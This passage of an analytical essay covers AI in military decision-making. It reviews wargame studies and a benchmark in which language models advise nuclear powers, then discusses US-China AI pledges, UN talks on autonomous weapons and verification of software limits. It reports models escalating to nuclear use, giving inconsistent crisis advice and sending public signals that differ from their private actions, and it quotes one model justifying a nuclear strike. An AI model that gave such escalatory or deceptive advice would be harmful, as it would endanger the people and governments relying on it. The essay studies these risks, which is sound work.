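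There is no public evidence that AI-assisted targeting has caused a crisis in this way. The fast targeting in Iran is a poor test, because the government had already decided to start that war and Iran had no nuclear weapons. The false chatbot report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship is a closer example, because China has nuclear weapons and the process presumably looked routine to most participants.

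### Similar advisers for a battalion and a president

A president who doubts a report from the field can ask a diplomat or an intelligence chief, who will probably have different worries and sources. If the field staff, the diplomat and the intelligence chief all rely on similar models, the president may hear the same mistake three times and take it for independent agreement. Most nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model can still influence those decisions by drafting the options, so it matters what advice models give in a crisis.

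The best-known early experiment, now mostly of historical interest, comes from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers created eight imaginary nations, all run by the same model. Over 14 simulated days, the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from peaceful negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, one of them peaceful, and ran each combination ten times.

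All five models escalated early, sometimes very suddenly, and tended to build up their armed forces even though they could have disarmed. Nuclear strikes were rare. From the peaceful start, they made up about 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training once justified a nuclear attack by writing, "We have it! Let's use it." Nuclear strikes made up about 7 percent of that version's actions.

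Nobody would choose any of these models today. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer ones and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Payne, who teaches at King's College London, ran 21 games totaling 329 turns.

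At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Nuclear threats and strikes mostly provoked the opponent, which backed down only about a quarter of the time. Deadlines also made a big difference. GPT-5.2 might have seemed safe to a tester who saw only the games without a deadline, where it was restrained and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, often by escalating steeply near the end.

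Payne also had each model play against itself, which roughly simulates two rival governments taking advice from the same model. The game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and was over by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. These results are weak evidence because each model played itself only once, but they suggest that having the same adviser on both sides could make a crisis either calmer or much worse.

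The 95 percent figure made many headlines, but it is easy to misread. An average game had about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices, and a single tactical nuclear strike was enough for a game to count toward the figure. The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory won the game, so a model that made concessions would have been playing badly.

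The game also included random accidents, which could only make an action more extreme. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, and an accident escalated it to all-out war. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

Games like these are evidence about models, but Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating them as evidence about human leaders. Analysts use wargames largely to learn how people reason under pressure, which a game without people can't show. Panda and Reddie plausibly attribute the models' behavior to the published literature on nuclear strategy, which contains much about threats and resolve but relatively little about how to accept a defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence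 depends on it, and officials share many of their doubts only in private meetings that are absent from the models' training data.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found less escalation than Payne did. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios and put them to eight models, changing the country that the model advised and sometimes the wording. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. (Some of the researchers work for Scale AI, a company that develops AI for the US military.) In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of their answers and to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. The difference from Payne's results may be due to the format, since a single question has no score and no opponent to beat.

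The models' inconsistency may matter more than their averages. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent of them, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. The models also chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, although Jensen and colleagues note that some of this may reflect real differences in strategy. Restraint in a crisis didn't always carry over to other subjects. Claude never chose to use nuclear weapons, but it was less willing to cooperate on arms control than most of the other models.

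Even if a battalion's planners and a president put the same question to the same model, they may get different answers by chance. Asking several times would reveal this variation. Asking a different model would help reveal tendencies that one model shows every time, because the researchers found significant differences on crisis questions in 27 of the 28 pairs of models.

The language a model works in can also change its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear power against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a further test, Touchent kept the question in English and specified the language of the reasoning. Claude recommended a launch in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned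 in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. Most of the other models recommended a launch nearly every time in any language.

Launching always won this game, and the instructions never mentioned civilians, so the rates are a poor guide to a real crisis. But Tokyo and Washington could conceivably get different advice from the same model about the same threat, and each might wonder whether the other knew something it didn't.

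None of these experiments included a leader who was free to ignore the advice. West Point cadets were fairly good at resisting an AI's wrong answers about aircraft. That is mildly encouraging, but a rival's intentions are much harder to judge than the shape of an aircraft's tail.

### Was the line ever clear?

The line between tactical and strategic decisions was blurred long before AI. On 27 October 1962, perhaps the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 without permission from Moscow. President Kennedy decided not to retaliate. Since then, better communications have often let leaders watch raids live and interfere in their details. Shared networks can therefore draw a president into tactical decisions, as well as let a captain's decision have strategic effects.

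Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, thinks that what automation achieves depends more on institutions than on algorithms. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that AI makes prediction cheaper, which makes good data and human judgment more valuable. Companies can supply both because they work under stable rules and shared standards, but war involves deception, rare events and bitter disagreement about aims. Lindsay expects AI to work best in the parts of an armed force that most resemble a business, and to make military organisations more complicated.

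The article cites a warning from the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel on President Reagan's missile defense program. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for. Programmers normally make military software reliable by repairing it in the field, but this war would last 30 to 90 minutes, too short for such repairs.

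Some of Lindsay's argument now looks weak. He wrote that war "at machine speed" is always ten years away, and in 2026 staff using Maven did hours of targeting work in minutes. But many of their targets were fixed sites on existing lists, about as stable a problem as there is in war, and bad data contributed to the worst known mistake. His argument also applies to the captains and their radars. The danger came from an order that let each captain strike any radar, and the government could have changed that order without changing the software.

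Other writers expect AI to change armed forces gradually. Ding and Dafoe's comparison of AI with electricity suggests that the main effects could take decades, which would give governments time to rewrite their rules on who approves what. This is less reassuring for satellites and data centers, because armed forces already depend on them.

The argument about shared targets holds up best against these objections. It requires only that soldiers and civilians use the same sites, so it would hold even if the AI were mediocre, and Iran has already hit some of those sites. It is much less certain that such attacks could start a nuclear war. The ability to strike distant targets cheaply is also real, but so far it comes more from drones and smuggling than from AI. Speed is a serious risk mainly where governments delegate broadly and review rarely, so better orders could reduce that risk a good deal.

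The evidence is weakest for the claim that similar advisers will lead governments into escalation, since it comes from models playing each other or answering multiple-choice questions. A government could test the claim fairly easily by giving a model to a randomly chosen half of the teams in its next crisis exercise and comparing what the two halves decide.

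## Can rivals agree on limits?

A government can rewrite its own orders and run crisis exercises without asking anyone, but these steps can't make a rival slow down. An agreement might, either by making each side more confident that the other is waiting or by reducing what each gains from rushing.

In the game with two navies, waiting was the better choice if the chance that the rival was rushing was below one third. Suppose a navy puts that chance at 40 percent, and the two sides then agree to some monitoring. If the monitors catch a share *d* of rushing rivals and never raise a false alarm, a period without an alarm lowers the navy's estimate to

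0.4(1 − d) / (1 − 0.4d).

This is below one third when *d* is above 25 percent, so even monitors who miss most breaches could be good enough. But if the navy would lose 20 points instead of 10 by trailing, it should wait only if the chance is below one in eight, which would require the monitors to catch about 79 percent of breaches.

In the version of the game where a navy that rushed alone came out 4 points ahead, confidence isn't enough to prevent cheating. If monitors caught half of all breaches, the penalty would have to be more than 8 points to deter it.

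### Declarations that the main rivals didn't share

In February 2023, on the last day of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), the Biden administration released a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The US text was meant to be much more specific than the summit's own, according to *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student project for the UN's disarmament research institute. The declaration's signatories include Britain, Canada, the EU states, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, but not China or Russia.

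Under the declaration, states should follow international law and build military AI with methods, data and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". Each country's own staff therefore do the checking, and other countries get no right to inspect. The declaration also isn't legally binding. Outsiders would probably learn of a breach only from a leak, an accident or a domestic watchdog, such as the congressional auditors who found much of the Pentagon's responsible AI plan unfinished.

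By the REAIM summit of February 2026, the United States had lost interest in this kind of statement. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the summit's document, "Pathways to Action", and the United States and China declined. Grantland and colleagues connect the American refusal with the AI Action Plan, in which the Trump administration complained that "too many" international efforts promoted "burdensome" regulations.

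The document may still help the 35 signatories to work together. It does nothing to calm the rivalry between the two countries with the most reason to fear each other. (Refusing to sign is arguably more honest than signing and carrying on as before.)

### A pledge about nuclear weapons

The United States and China agreed on one narrow point when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru on 16 November 2024: people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Each side put the point in writing; *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, notes that the Chinese government's summary of the meeting repeated it. The White House added that both leaders saw a need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

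This was a statement by two leaders, not a treaty, so it created no legal duty. A breach would also be extremely hard to notice because it would happen inside the most secret part of a state's armed forces. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system, which automated part of the decision to launch, as a precedent. They think automation might appeal to weaker nuclear states that are losing ground. The Soviet Union didn't announce its system during the Cold War, which suggests a breach could go unnoticed for years.

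Leaders will probably keep the pledge anyway, because few of them would want a machine to take this decision from them. But because the pledge requires them to give up so little, it is weak evidence of how either country will use AI elsewhere. It also covers only the decision itself, so a president woken at 3 a.m. who simply followed a model's advice would not be breaking it.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

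Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced two further commitments, to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' published versions side by side. The wording is nearly identical, and the main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. China's short official announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), includes both commitments.

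A breach would be easy to notice, since one side would stop attending or answering, but that is partly because the text requires so little. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to report.

The dialogue is also part of the trade talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that the leaders of those talks, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, set it up and have held a first session. According to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, Bessent has suggested that it could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber or biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. These dangers threaten both countries, so they are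 easier to discuss than what the Pentagon and the PLA are doing with AI.

The US and Chinese militaries have a separate forum, a working group on crisis communication, which first met in Washington on 2–3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement.

The history of such channels is discouraging. Beijing suspended a hotline with Washington in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two governments agreed to restore it in November 2023 but then made little use of it. A government that cuts off contact to show anger will do so during a crisis, when a false alarm is most dangerous.

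Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and what they agreed depends on whose account one reads:

- Trump said that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports.
- Bessent told the television channel CNBC that both presidents wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the interview at length.
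- In the Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays this without mentioning military decisions.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding Bessent described. The fullest public version therefore comes from a television interview with Bessent, an American official, who gave two different rules. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

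These rules would have very different effects. If a general orders an offensive and autonomous drones then choose a thousand targets, the narrower rule would allow it because a human launched the operation. The broader rule would require somebody to be involved in each choice, though "involved" might mean no more than watching a screen. Neither rule would have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because a person approved it.

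TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear rules about which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. Liao also thinks experts have yet to work out concrete scenarios in which AI errors start or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, negotiators can't easily tell which decisions most need limits.

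### The United Nations and autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, names India, Israel, Russia and the United States in *UN* (2025) as the states that have repeatedly blocked talks on a binding treaty.

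In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) quotes the text, which lists an arms race, miscalculation and escalation among the risks. But the resolution only set up more consultations, because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed a mandate for treaty talks.

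Before the Geneva conference of November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating a set of rules. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). The delegates reached a compromise at about 4:30 a.m. on 21 November.

A compromise reached at UN talks gives a group of government experts two years to draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" the rules instead (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*), and none are in place yet.

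Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might fall short. Critics were harsher, and Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons now have to choose between the Geneva talks and the UN General Assembly. The states that build these weapons take part in the Geneva talks, but they can veto anything that would constrain them. A majority in the General Assembly could adopt a strong treaty without those states, but the treaty would not bind any state that refused to join. In either forum, a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would leave out most of the military AI now in use, including decision-support systems.

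### Why is software harder to verify than missiles?

Satellites can count missile silos but not software. Rendall and colleagues add that assessments of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments might not even agree whether a proposed limit would treat them equally.

Suppose a treaty bans drones that choose their own targets. In March an inspector visits a base and finds 1,000 drones, each of which needs a pilot's approval before it attacks. In April an engineer spends one night installing an update that removes this requirement but leaves the drones looking the same.

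Inspectors with permanent access to the software might catch the update, but they would also learn what the drones recognise, how they navigate when jammed and perhaps what sort of paint would fool them. Inspectors can count covered warheads without learning how to defeat them, but it is much harder to check how software behaves without learning its weaknesses.

Sealed records could solve part of this problem. Each time a drone attacked, its owner would record who approved the target and when, then compute a short code from the record and send only the code to the rival. The code would reveal nothing about the attack, but changing one word of the record would produce a different code. If a dispute arose, the owner could open that one record and prove that nobody had altered it since. This wouldn't prove that the record was true, or that the owner had recorded every attack.

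Rivals could also limit something visible, such as the number of large drones, though small ones are easy to hide and buy. Data centers are visible too, but capping them would affect hospitals and banks as much as armies. Rendall and colleagues mention the possibility that very advanced AI could help monitor agreements. But it might be equally good at helping a state hide a breach.

### What could rivals do with less trust?

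Some measures don't require either side to open its software. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a speech in which Bessent mentioned prompt warnings of serious incidents and an exchange of practices for testing models before release. Another approach is to keep AI out of a named function, as the 2024 nuclear pledge does. The last two columns of this table are inferences.

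| Measure | What each side does | What it gives away | How the rival would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Warns the other when an AI failure could look like an attack | One failure at a time | It learns of a failure that nobody reported |
| Exchange of testing practice | Shares methods for finding faults | How its testers work | It probably wouldn't, because a state can share good methods and not use them |
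| AI kept out of a named function | Leaves the job to people | Almost nothing | Through spies, a defector or a disaster |

Incident notification is the easiest measure to start. If US forces had boarded the Chinese ship because of a chatbot's false report, a quick call might have kept the mistake from becoming a crisis. But a government planning a real attack could also falsely blame its software. A warning is more believable if the caller accepts a disadvantage at the same time, such as grounding every drone of the same type, and if its earlier warnings about minor failures proved true.

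Notification limits the damage from accidents but doesn't make either side test more. It could even encourage haste, since *Safety Not Guaranteed* found that people may respond to a safer technology by using riskier versions of it.

Sharing testing methods deals more directly with the fear of falling behind. If better methods cut a year of trials to three months, a careful force would trail a hasty one for less time and have less reason to skip the trials. Sharing would sometimes help the enemy's weapons work. To limit that risk, the two sides could start with tests for faults that endanger both, such as a model mistaking a satellite launch for a missile attack, and leave out combat tasks like sinking ships.

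A ban on using AI for a particular function works best if the function is narrow. "AI may not issue a launch order" is fairly clear, while "humans must be involved" can mean almost anything. Rivals could extend the nuclear pledge to cover the judgment that an attack is under way, since a leader who receives a false warning from a machine may make a terrible decision even if the machine plays no further part.

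### Do limits restrain only the side that keeps them?

The main objection to agreed limits is that a promise nobody can check binds only honest governments. It may also constrain open governments more than secretive ones. American auditors, judges and reporters have exposed a good deal about how the Pentagon uses AI, but the best-known newspaper on China's military belongs to the body that runs that military. So if both countries broke the same promise, the American breach would probably become public first.

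Agreements between states also don't cover many of the people who might use these weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told KPBS that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, including for criminal groups. Hehir meant this as a reason to set limits quickly, but a skeptic could reasonably see it as a reason against them, because a state that gave up such weapons might still have to fight opponents who hadn't.

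Supporters can answer that some limits are worth keeping whatever the rival does. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told the same outlet that letting an algorithm decide who lives and dies crosses a moral line, however good the technology becomes. Anyone who accepts this has no reason to wait for the other side to adopt limits first, just as an army may not shoot prisoners because its enemy does. Hinds also argued that a commander must remain accountable, because nobody can hold a machine responsible for breaking the law. But not all governments that want fewer restrictions accept the moral argument, so it can't secure a treaty by itself.

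Acting early also has a practical advantage, because armed forces will give up a weapon more easily before they have built their plans and careers around it. Activists say that drones able to strike by themselves have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used, according to WFTV.

The strength of the objection depends on how much of a military disadvantage a limit creates for the side that keeps it. Ukraine's drones need automatic guidance to get through Russian jamming. If a treaty banned that guidance as a form of autonomy, Ukraine would miss many of the targets it now hits, while Russia could keep hitting its own targets by cheating. No country fighting for its territory would accept such a treaty without excellent verification. The Red Cross's proposal, as A News describes it, would ban only autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict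 the rest. That might allow a drone that follows a tank its pilot has chosen.

By contrast, a government gives up very little by keeping a person in charge of its nuclear weapons, or by reporting a drone's malfunction before anyone mistakes it for an attack, even if its rival cheats. Washington and Beijing have made a start on both. They could also write down what they agreed in Shenzhen, including which operations count as "major" and what the human has to do. Either government could publish its own definition first and lose almost no military advantage.
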